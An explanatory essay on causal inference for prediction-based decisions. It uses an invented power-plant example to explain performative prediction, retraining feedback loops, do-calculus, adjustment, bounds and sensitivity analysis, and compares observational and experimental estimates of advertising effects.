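When a model's accuracy falls, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. This often works if the model itself did not cause the fall. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency department data from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because this was a simulation, the model's predictions could not affect who was admitted.

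At the plant, the predictions do affect the outcome. A model retrained on the shifts since the alarm arrived will learn that hot shifts trip 30% of the time. If the operators reduce load only when the predicted risk is above 40%, they will stop doing so, and the trip rate on hot shifts will return to 50%. The next retrained model will predict 50%, the operators will start reducing load again, and the cycle will repeat. Each model accurately describes its training data but becomes wrong as soon as the operators use it.

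*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives two medical examples. In the first, a high predicted risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination. A new model then rates the risk as low, and vaccination seems unnecessary. In the second, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If developers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug will look safer than it is.

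The first score estimates the probability of the outcome given a patient's features. Liley and colleagues point out that its replacement estimates the probability given those features and do(first score), which means calculating the first score and showing it to doctors. If the hospital then replaces the first score with the second, doctors no longer see the first score, so the condition behind the second score's estimates no longer holds.

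Retraining does not always lead to a cycle. Suppose the operators react gradually, reducing load on 50% of hot shifts when the predicted risk is 50%, on 40% when it is 40%, and so on. Successive models will predict 50%, 40%, 42% and 41.6%, and settle near 41.7%. Liley and colleagues prove that with repeated updating of this kind, predictions settle if people react weakly enough to the score, and otherwise tend to alternate between two values. They consider neither outcome desirable. The settled prediction of 41.7% is accurate, but it is a weighted average of the 50% risk at full load and the 30% risk at reduced load, so it doesn't give an operator the two separate risks she needs to decide what to do.

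In the radiotherapy example, retraining makes the harm permanent. The new model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, and 20% of them survive, so the mismatch that might have alerted someone is gone. The centre's new records also contain no treated patients with fast tumours, so nobody can use those records to learn that treatment would help.

The updating problem has arisen in practice in Scotland, where the health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. General practitioners could already see version 3 while researchers were developing version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that the practitioners may have acted on the old scores, which complicates the update. Liley and colleagues suggest never calculating scores for one group of people, so that developers always have data that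 the scores haven't influenced. Ansari and colleagues say that withholding predictions raises ethical concerns once clinicians rely on them, because patients without scores may be at greater risk.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of these effects. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In standard machine learning, developers look for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model, which gives two different meanings to "best":

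- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that result from using the stable one. Retraining it would return the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller error when each is judged on the data that result from its own use.

A biased coin illustrates the difference. The chance of heads depends on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and on the prediction itself. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, where the developer chooses θ, and the true chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both set to 0.2, the results for X = +1 are as follows:

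| Choice of θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (ignores the prediction's influence) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 0.33 (optimal) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, yet it has the smallest error because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They connect steering with the power of digital platforms, which can profit by changing what their users do.

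A model can be "best" in both senses and still lead to bad outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, with the treatment threshold fixed at 50%, the retrained model that predicts 60% and 20% is both stable and optimal, with an average squared error of 0.20. Any model that leads the centre to treat patients with fast tumours has a larger error, because survival is harder to predict when the survival rate is 40% than when it is 20%. A developer who solved performative prediction perfectly would therefore choose the retrained model, even though 20 more patients die than if those with fast tumours were treated.

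Much of the theory is about when retraining reaches a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to one quickly if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes. The change is small enough if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how fast the data shift as the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and β measures how sensitive the error's slope is to changes in the data. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

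Economists had studied a simpler version of the question. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing economic forecasts would make them wrong by changing what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can account for the forecast's influence and still be right, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The plant's gradual operators meet this condition, and the accurate forecast for them is 41.7%. Operators with a 40% threshold change their behavior suddenly. Any forecast up to 40% leads to a 50% trip rate and any higher one leads to 30%, so no forecast for hot shifts can be right.

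A stable model may be a poor choice even when judged only by its error. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together if the model has only a weak effect on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructed cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model, when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. In some of these cases, retraining is certain to converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data from using a stable model never give a reason to doubt it.

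Later work has made the framework more realistic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys several extensions. In one, the prediction changes the outcome but not the features. For instance, some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, which may change whether they graduate but not their past grades. Another allows for people adapting slowly, as when loan applicants take years to learn what raises their score in a bank's model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for measuring statistical uncertainty when developers retrain a model repeatedly.

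### How often does this happen in practice?

The mechanism is hardly in doubt, since simple arithmetic can produce it, but how often it harms people is much less clear. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes performative predictions as common, occurring whenever a model makes predictions about people. This seems too broad, because a prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. Predictions that do change outcomes may change them only slightly, or for the better.

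Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Ansari and colleagues started from a real model but invented the clinicians' response to it. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records but invented the borrowers' response. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has deployed a series of models and recorded how the data changed each time. They note that doing so could be very expensive or even unethical.

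Real decisions also rarely fit the assumptions behind the table of rising and falling AUCs. In the original plant example, operators already reduced load on 80% of hot shifts and 20% of normal ones. If they respond to a model's predictions by reducing load on every hot shift and no normal one, trips will fall by 20 on hot shifts and rise by 5 on normal ones. The AUC will fall from 0.69 to 0.66, and an analyst could not tell from that drop that trips fell overall but rose on normal shifts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out whether a model did harm after an organisation deployed it without a proper evaluation.

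A lack of reported cases would not be very reassuring, because the usual checks are poor at finding them. American and European medical regulators have published guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues say it focuses on predictive performance, which improves in the radiotherapy example as more patients die. Tracking patients' outcomes is better, but outcomes can also change with the season or with other changes in care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer to give the model to randomly selected caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, this comparison would show 40% survival with the model and 50% without it.

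## What a causal model adds, and what it has to assume

Most organisations start with only their records, not a randomised comparison. A causal model adds assumptions about how those records were produced, which the records do not contain.

### The plant as three equations

A structural causal model, as Bareinboim and colleagues define it, has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution for them; the variables the model explains; and an equation for each explained variable. For the invented plant, let A, B and C be independent background variables, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

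- heat ← hot if A is below 0.5, otherwise normal
- load ← reduced if B is below 0.8 on a hot shift or below 0.2 on a normal one, otherwise full
- trip ← yes if C is below a limit, which is 0.50 for hot equipment at full load, 0.30 for hot at reduced load, 0.10 for normal at full load and 0.05 for normal at reduced load

Each arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. Running these equations many times reproduces the percentages in the plant's log, including trips on 25% of the shifts with reduced load and 18% of the others.

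An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. For do(load reduced), the second line becomes "load ← reduced", and the equations give the 17.5% trip rate reported earlier. Replacing that line with "load ← full" gives 30%.

With the equations, we can also answer the imagining question exactly, which we could not do earlier. If hot equipment tripped at full load, C must have been below 0.50. Reducing load would have prevented the trip if C was between 0.30 and 0.50, which is 40% of such cases. But if we rewrite the third line so that hot equipment at reduced load trips when C is above 0.70, the answer becomes 100%, even though the log and the results of any experiment would stay the same.

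At the plant, the records make a useful action look harmful. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example of the opposite error. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug helps these patients but kills the others. Resistance usually shows up as high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. If we replace the doctors' equation with "treat everyone", survival is 25%, and with "treat no one" it is 40%. The doctors' own practice gives 44%, because they mostly treat the people the drug helps. A system that relied on the comparison in the records and recommended the drug to everyone would lower survival from 44% to 25%.

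### The causal hierarchy theorem

Anyone who knew the true equations could answer all these questions, but in practice people have to infer the equations from data. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved, shows why data alone are usually not enough. For almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on one level of the hierarchy (seeing, doing or imagining) but differs from it on the level above.

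"Almost every" here means that if we drew a model at random from all those with a given set of variables, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5. Exceptions do exist, though. If a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X, then data from observation and experiment are also enough to answer every question about imagining.

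Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any causal model, there is always another that fits the same observational records but predicts different effects of actions. The exceptions behind the "almost" all concern the step from predicting an action's effects to imagining what would have happened under a different action, so they don't matter to someone choosing what to do.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a companion result that measures the size of the set of exceptions by how close models are to one another, without needing a probability distribution. It implies that no amount of data could verify an assumption strong enough to turn experimental results into counterfactual answers in general. This holds even if the time order of the variables is known.

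The plant example shows how the theorem affects a decision. If nobody had recorded heat, the log would contain only load and trips, and at least three models would fit it perfectly.

| Model | Trips if load is always reduced | Trips if load is never reduced | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators choose the load at random, and reducing it causes trips | 25% | 18% | Leave the load alone |
| Hidden heat influences both load and trips, as in the three equations | 17.5% | 30% | Reduce the load |
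| A hidden condition fixes both load and trips, and load has no effect | 21.5% | 21.5% | It makes no difference |

The third model follows the theorem's proof in making every recorded variable depend on a single hidden one. Earlier, an engineer could reject the reversed graph because she knew the order of events. That doesn't help her here, since the operators set the load before the trip in all three models. She has to know, or suspect, that something missing from the log influences both the load and the trip.

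Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, connect the theorem with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". It may still be possible to learn effects from records, but the theorem means that some causal knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

### Adjustment and weighting

Now put heat back in the log, and assume the plant's original three-arrow graph. The trip rate under do(load reduced) is an average over hot and normal shifts:

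P(trip given do(reduced)) = sum over heat of P(trip given do(reduced), heat) × P(heat given do(reduced))

Every term on the right still contains a "do", and the graph allows us to remove each one. Load has no influence on heat, so P(heat given do(reduced)) is just P(heat). And among shifts at the same temperature, nothing that affects trips also affects the choice of load, so it makes no difference whether someone set the load or we merely saw it. That leaves the adjustment formula, which uses only quantities from the log:

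P(trip given do(reduced)) = sum over heat of P(trip given reduced, heat) × P(heat)

- Load always reduced: 30% × 0.5 + 5% × 0.5 = 17.5%
- Load never reduced: 50% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 30%

The misleading 25% comes from the same two trip rates with different weights (30% × 0.8 + 5% × 0.2). Those weights are the mix of temperatures among shifts with reduced load, 80% of which were hot, whereas the formula uses the mix among all shifts.

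Inverse weighting reaches the same answers by using how operators chose the load. It weights each shift by 1 divided by the probability of that shift's load given its temperature. Operators rarely reduced load on normal shifts, so each normal shift with reduced load has to represent several without it.

| Shifts | Logged | Chance of that load | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, reduced | 120 trips in 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 150 trips in 500 |
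| Normal, reduced | 5 trips in 100 | 20% | 5 | 25 trips in 500 |
| Hot, not reduced | 50 trips in 100 | 20% | 5 | 250 trips in 500 |
| Normal, not reduced | 40 trips in 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 50 trips in 500 |

The top two rows add up to 175 trips in 1,000 shifts, or 17.5%, and the bottom two to 300, or 30%. With only two temperatures and two loads, adjustment and weighting must give the same answer. Real records may have hundreds of variables, so an analyst has to fit a model of the outcome to use adjustment, or a model of people's decisions to use weighting. Either model can be wrong, so the two answers may differ. How well such estimates match experiments has to be tested separately.

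Analysts do not need to record every confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test, the back-door criterion, for whether adjusting for a set of variables is enough. The set must contain nothing that the action affects, and it must block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. In the drug example, nobody records resistance, but it influences the doctors only through blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure is enough. If treated, all of the roughly 24% of patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of the other 76%. The weighted average is 25%, which is the correct survival rate if everyone is treated.

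### How the calculations fail

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) names the two conditions researchers most often rely on, overlap and no unrecorded confounding. The second fails when heat is missing from the log, and the results don't show that it has failed.

Overlap means that every kind of case in the records sometimes received each action being compared. If operators had reduced load on every hot shift, the log would contain no hot shifts at full load. The adjustment formula would need a trip rate for shifts that never happened, and the weight would be 1 divided by 0. Software may still produce a number by extrapolating from normal shifts. The same problem arises with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

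Near-failures of overlap are harder to notice. Suppose operators had left the load alone on just 2 of the 500 hot shifts. Each of those two shifts would carry a weight of 250. The estimated trip rate for never reducing load would be 5% if neither tripped, 30% if one did, and 55% if both did. An analyst can look for this problem in the log by counting the cases of each kind that received each action, but she can't find a missing confounder that way.

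The action also has to be well defined. "Load reduced" might cover both small cuts and deep ones. Suppose operators made 200 of each on hot shifts, with a trip rate of 45% after small cuts and 15% after deep ones. The log would show 120 trips in 400 shifts, as before, but that 30% rate would describe neither kind of cut. An operator who followed the advice by making a small cut would face a 45% trip rate. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. People can become or stop being obese in many ways, and these may affect the heart differently, so "the effect of obesity on heart disease" has no single value.

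Another condition is that one case's action does not affect another case's outcome. Wang and colleagues point to vaccines, which can also protect the neighbours of the people who receive them. At the plant, suppose a second unit has to take over the load the first one sheds, which raises the second unit's trip rate by 15 points. The first unit's log would correctly show a benefit of 12.5 points, but the plant as a whole would have 2.5 more trips per 100 shifts. If both units tried to shed load at once, neither could pass it to the other, so a log of occasional cuts would be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that both units follow.

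Analysts can also go wrong by adjusting for too many variables. Suppose the log includes pressure, measured after the operators set the load, and reducing load works entirely by lowering the pressure. Pressure is high on 60% of shifts at full load and 20% at reduced load, whatever the temperature. Hot equipment trips on 70% of high-pressure shifts and 20% of low-pressure ones, which gives the same trip rates as before, 50% at full load and 30% at reduced load.

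An analyst might adjust for both heat and pressure. Among hot shifts, she would find a trip rate of 70% at either load when pressure was high, and 20% at either load when it was low. Normal shifts would show the same pattern. She would wrongly conclude that reducing load does nothing, because comparing only shifts with the same pressure hides the effect that load has by changing the pressure. This is why the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for anything the action affects. The same caution applies to the late "admission" findings in the pneumonia records.

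### Do-calculus

Pressure is the wrong variable to adjust for, but analysts can use it to estimate the effect of load even when nobody has recorded heat. They can find such methods with do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain "do". Each rule applies only if certain variables are unconnected in the causal graph after particular arrows are removed.

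- The first rule adds or drops an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
- The second swaps doing for seeing.
- The third adds or drops an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The derivation of the adjustment formula used the third rule for heat and the second for trips. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do", we can compute the effect from the records. Other researchers later proved that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of steps removes every "do", the graph and the records do not determine the effect.

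Suppose the plant's log has load, pressure and trips, but not heat. The shifts divide up like this:

| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduced | 59 trips in 100 shifts (59%) | 66 trips in 400 shifts (16.5%) |
| Load not reduced | 78 trips in 300 shifts (26%) | 12 trips in 200 shifts (6%) |

Hidden heat still confounds load and trips. But it does not confound load and pressure, so the effect of load on pressure is what it appears to be: high pressure on 20% of shifts with reduced load and 60% of the others. Heat does confound pressure and trips, though only by way of the operators' choice of load. Adjusting for load therefore gives the effect of pressure. Half of all shifts had reduced load, so the trip rate is (59% + 26%)/2 = 42.5% if someone sets the pressure high and (16.5% + 6%)/2 = 11.25% if someone sets it low. Putting the two steps together:

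- Load always reduced: 0.2 × 42.5% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 17.5%
- Load never reduced: 0.6 × 42.5% + 0.4 × 11.25% = 30%

These answers are correct, even though the log contains no temperatures. Researchers call this method the front-door adjustment. It assumes that load affects trips only through pressure and that heat affects pressure only through load, and an engineer would have to vouch for both assumptions. If hot equipment also ran at higher pressure for some other reason, the result would be wrong. I expect few real processes to satisfy both assumptions exactly.

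Some derivations are much less obvious. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a graph where neither adjustment nor the front-door method works. Pearl recalls trying all his favourite shortcuts on it without success until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the log records only load and trips, and nobody can justify a causal graph, the data still limit how much reducing load could change the trip rate. With reduced load, 125 of 500 shifts tripped. The other 500 shifts ran at full load, and anywhere from none to all of them might have tripped if operators had reduced it. So if load is always reduced, the trip rate is between 125 and 625 in 1,000, or 12.5% to 62.5%. By the same reasoning, it is between 9% and 59% if load is never reduced. Reducing load might therefore prevent up to 46.5 trips per 100 shifts or cause up to 53.5.

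The court example, where the true risk lay between 6% and 46%, used the same arithmetic. Such bounds are often called assumption-free, although they still require a well-defined action and no spillover. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the range for the effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. More logged data can't narrow this range, so an analyst who wants a narrower one has to add assumptions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares methods for computing bounds, cites the economist Charles Manski's point that the result becomes less credible as the analyst assumes more.

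At the plant, it is fairly safe to assume that operators reduced load on the riskier shifts, meaning shifts that would have tripped at least as often as the others at either load. The range for the trip rate then becomes 12.5% to 25% if load is always reduced and 18% to 59% if it never is. This rules out any harm above 7 points, but it doesn't show that reducing load helps. If an engineer could show that reducing load never causes a trip, the ranges would be 12.5% to 21.5% and 21.5% to 59%. The direction of the effect would then be certain, but only because of the engineer's finding, and the log data would add only a limit on the size of the benefit.

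Maringgele writes that applied researchers rarely use bounds, partly because they lack software and guidance on which method to choose. A more basic reason may be that an operator can do little with a range from 46.5 points better to 53.5 points worse.

Sensitivity analysis falls between reporting a single number and reporting the widest possible range. The analyst asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that, at the same load, the trip rate would be *d* percentage points higher in the reduced-load shifts than in the others. Half the shifts are in each group, so the overall trip rate would be 25 − *d*/2 percent if load were always reduced and 18 + *d*/2 percent if it never were. Reducing load therefore changes the trip rate by 7 − *d* points.

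| Extra risk on the reduced-load shifts (*d*) | Effect of always reducing load, compared with never |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 7 points more trips |
| 7 points | No difference |
| 15 points | 8 points fewer trips |
| 24 points | 17 points fewer trips |

The log does not contain *d*, but an engineer can have an informed opinion about it. She needs only to judge whether the shifts the operators chose were more than 7 points riskier than the rest. In the invented plant, those shifts were 24 points riskier at full load and 15 points riskier at reduced load. The average is 19.5, so the true effect is 7 − 19.5 = −12.5 points.

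The same method can test an estimate that already adjusts for heat. Reducing load seems to prevent 20 trips per 100 hot shifts. An unlogged noise could explain all of this apparent benefit only if the hot shifts left at full load were already 20 percentage points riskier than the ones operators protected. But operators who hear a worrying noise are more likely to reduce load, which would make the true benefit larger than 20 points. The engineer can therefore be fairly confident in the advice, even though some confounding probably went unrecorded.

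Wu and Wang list other options for when a confounder is missing from the data. One is an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the action. If a rota assigned cautious and relaxed supervisors to shifts regardless of the equipment's condition, an analyst could compare their shifts. Another is a negative control, such as an outcome that the action cannot have affected. If reduced load is associated with trips from the week before, a hidden factor links the two. Both methods require new assumptions, for instance that cautious supervisors don't also maintain the equipment better.

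### Where the graph comes from

Nearly everything so far depends on knowing the graph, which usually comes from people who know the process. They can often say which events come first and what the operators could see. They are less reliable about which arrows to leave out, because it is hard to be sure that one thing does not influence another.

Records can sometimes show that an expert's graph is wrong. The graph with pressure in it has no arrow from heat to pressure, so among shifts with the same load, pressure should be high equally often on hot and normal shifts. An analyst can check this if the log includes heat. A difference would refute the graph, but equal rates would also be consistent with other graphs. The simple graph of heat, load and trips can't be tested this way, because it connects every pair of variables and so fits any log.

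According to Yang and Bareinboim, graphical models with stronger assumptions can answer more questions, but their assumptions are harder to test. Random sampling can test assumptions about seeing, and randomised trials can test assumptions about doing. Some assumptions about imagining cannot be tested by any experiment, though a few others become testable if the experimenter can find out what people would have chosen for themselves.

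Causal discovery algorithms try to learn the graph from the data, usually by looking for variables that are unrelated once others are held fixed. Bareinboim and colleagues show the difficulty with two models. In one, X influences Z and Z influences Y. In the other, Y influences Z and Z influences X. In both models, X and Y are unrelated among cases with the same Z, and there are no other such relationships to find, so this kind of search can't tell the models apart. If each variable copies the previous one with a 10% error rate, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 82% of cases under the first model and 50% under the second.

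Stronger assumptions let us learn more about a causal model from observational data. According to Ibeling and Icard, observational data are enough to learn any model if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. If hidden common causes are possible and the effects and noise are unrestricted, observational data can never determine the model.

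Many algorithms also assume faithfulness, meaning that no two influences cancel out exactly. Ibeling and Icard note that for any fixed graph such cancellations have probability zero, in the same sense as the exceptions to the hierarchy theorem. That is reassuring for processes nobody controls, but operators try to cancel out dangers. If operators reduced load by just enough to make hot shifts trip as often as normal ones, heat and trips would be unrelated in the log. The arrow from heat to trip is the one they most need to know about, and an algorithm that assumed faithfulness would remove it.

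The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different objection to discovery in his blog review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*. In the problems he has worked on, he says, everything is connected to everything else, so there is no sparse graph to find. This seems right for much of social science, but it may matter less at a plant, where engineers have designed many parts to be independent.

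Experiments avoid most of these difficulties. The plant could toss a coin to set the load on each of 400 shifts. The first model in the table of rivals predicts that reducing the load would raise the trip rate by 7 percentage points, while the second predicts that it would lower the rate by 12.5 points. An experiment with 400 shifts would almost always be enough to tell these two models apart, and it would lead to about nine more trips than the operators' usual practice. It would take more shifts to distinguish the first model from the third, in which load has no effect.

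*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing experiments efficiently. The method starts with candidate models that fit the observations and runs only experiments for which the remaining candidates predict different results. After each experiment, it drops the models that predicted incorrectly. It stops when no experiment within a cost limit could distinguish between the remaining models.

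The researchers tested the method on neural networks trained to read images of three coloured digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. Ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers did not match the digit's shape 26% of the time, which suggests that the networks had relied partly on colour. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

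The procedure's guarantee holds only if the true model is on the original list. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, some guarantees were worthless, and the procedure did not reveal this. Twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of the worthless guarantees. Editing an image also takes almost no effort, but running 13.6 experiments per patient is not possible.

### Disputes over the framework

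Researchers disagree about how much of this framework a decision-maker needs. Their disagreement over graphs and potential outcomes is mostly about convenience. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that structural equations and potential outcomes are formally equivalent under common assumptions. Wang and colleagues see the two as complementary, but note that in practice an analyst who uses potential outcomes can assume no hidden confounding for just one effect, such as that of load on trips. Structural equations with independent background variables, like A, B and C above, make that assumption about the whole system.

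The statistician Philip Dawid raises a deeper objection in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). He argues that most of what people call causal inference is really "assisted decision making". Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes it and one if she doesn't. She does not need to suppose that both outcomes already exist, one of which she can never observe.

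Dawid's alternative adds a switch to the model. At the plant it would have three positions: operators choose the load as usual, someone sets the load to reduced, or someone sets it to full. The causal assumptions are then statements about what stays the same when the switch moves. Two are enough here. The proportion of hot shifts is the same in every position, and so is the trip rate for a given heat and load. The same two assumptions removed the "do" from the adjustment formula, so Dawid's approach also gives 17.5% and 30%. He insists that a graph expresses only assumptions of this kind, and that nobody should read further causal claims into the direction of an arrow.

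Richardson and Robins (2023), who work with potential outcomes, replied warmly to Dawid in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*. They welcome his emphasis on transparent and testable assumptions, but observe that his newer theory commits him to more than his earlier one did, because it requires an "intention to treat" variable. At the plant, that would be the load an operator was going to choose before someone overruled her. They show that, with this variable, his theory is essentially equivalent to a type of graph that already includes potential outcomes.

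The remaining dispute is about chance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces it to Pearl's view that anyone can turn a model with probabilities into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables. The number C does this in the plant's third equation by fixing in advance whether each shift would trip at each load. If C stands for something real, such as the exact state of a bearing, then there is a true answer to whether reducing load would have prevented last night's trip. If trips are partly due to pure chance, C may be only a mathematical convenience.

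Wang and colleagues repeat an example that shows why an operator can usually ignore this question. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin toss. You say heads and the coin lands tails, so saying tails would have won you the money. But before the next toss, heads and tails are equally good choices.

Gelman doubts the other half of Pearl's framework. He does not think the do-operator makes sense "as a general construct", and says that Pearl complicates statistical problems by adding causal structure to them. He adds that many thoughtful people find the approach valuable and that it may be the best one for them. Pearl replied by asking whether anyone can make progress on applied causal problems without dealing with identification, which means showing that the available data and assumptions determine the effect. Gelman answered that he had never suggested otherwise and that his own textbook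 has three chapters on causal inference, so the two agree that assumptions are needed.

His review does not explain what is wrong with the do-operator, but the condition that an action be well defined suggests one problem. Wang and colleagues note that structural equation models typically assume that interventions on every variable make sense. At the plant, do(load reduced) is clear enough, because the operator has a control for load. But do(heat normal) could mean turning on a fan, waiting an hour or replacing a bearing, and each might change the trip rate by a different amount. A decision-support system can avoid the problem by using "do" only for actions the operator can take, and by describing exactly how she would carry out each one.

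## How far effect estimates from records can be trusted

Adjustment and weighting gave the right answers at the invented plant because we had stipulated that heat was the only confounder. For some real actions, where an experiment has already measured the effect, researchers can estimate it again from records alone and compare the two results. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde did this for a job-training programme. Later tests have found errors in the estimates from records ranging from negligible to several times the size of the effect.

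### Advertising on Facebook

The largest of these tests, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.3 million users. In each one, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who might see the ad, or a control group, who could not. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, such as viewing a page, adding an item to a cart and buying it, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

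In an invented campaign, the test and control groups each have 100,000 users, and 80,000 of the test group see the ad. Of those 80,000, 880 buy the product, as do 100 of the 20,000 who don't see it. The test group therefore makes 980 purchases, while the control group makes 900, so the ad caused 80 purchases. The people who saw it would otherwise have made 800 purchases, so the "lift" is 10%. An advertiser without a control group would compare the 1.1% purchase rate among people who saw the ad with the 0.5% rate among those who didn't, and would estimate the lift at 120%.

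Gordon and colleagues set the control groups aside and tried to recover the true lift from the test groups alone. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. They used two methods:

- Matching sorts users into 100 bands by their estimated chance of seeing the ad, and compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each band.
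- Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict the outcome, and combines them in a way that limits the damage from errors in either. It estimates effects only for users left out of the training data.

| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
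| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If a campaign breaks even at a lift of 20%, an advertiser would stop it based on the experiment's 5% but continue it based on the estimate of 24%. Individual estimates were often further from the experimental results than these medians suggest. The median gap between double machine learning and the experiment was 57 percentage points for final steps and 115 for early steps. Chance variation in the experiments can't explain gaps of this size, because three-quarters of the experiments were large enough to have at least a 50% chance of detecting a lift of 10%.

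The adjustments helped, with double machine learning coming closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four-fifths of cases. But it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome. Both methods did better on campaigns seeking new customers than on those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, though the errors were still large.

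Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space to show a user an ad, and the winner depends partly on constantly updated estimates of how that user will respond. Advertising platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction. Two users who look identical in the stored data may therefore have had different estimates at the time of the auction, and the one who saw the ad may already have been closer to buying. Lack of overlap is a less likely explanation, since similar users often miss an ad by chance, for example because the advertiser's daily budget has run out.

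A 2019 study by Gordon and other colleagues had used only 15 experiments, older methods and fewer user features, so it left open whether better models and richer data would solve the problem. The later results make that unlikely unless the data cover the auctions themselves. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study that supports this view, in which Tunuguntla built his own bidding system, kept the data on each bid request, and obtained an estimate that agreed with an experiment.

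### Would a pretrained model do better?

A newer kind of estimator is a neural network that developers pretrain on a very large number of simulated data sets. Each data set comes from a causal model they generated, so they know the true effects and can train the network to estimate them. An analyst can then use the network to get an estimate from a new data set without choosing a method or fitting a model.

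This could save a lot of work and reduce errors in choosing a model, but it can't make up for a confounder missing from the records. When heat was left out of the plant's log, three causal models fitted the log perfectly. In these models, always reducing load, compared with never reducing it, raised the trip rate by 7 points, lowered it by 12.5 points or had no effect. A network's estimate from this log would therefore depend on which worlds its developers chose to simulate. If they simulated only worlds without hidden confounders, a well-trained network would estimate a rise of 7 points. If they simulated worlds like these three equally often, its average estimate would be a fall of about 2 points.

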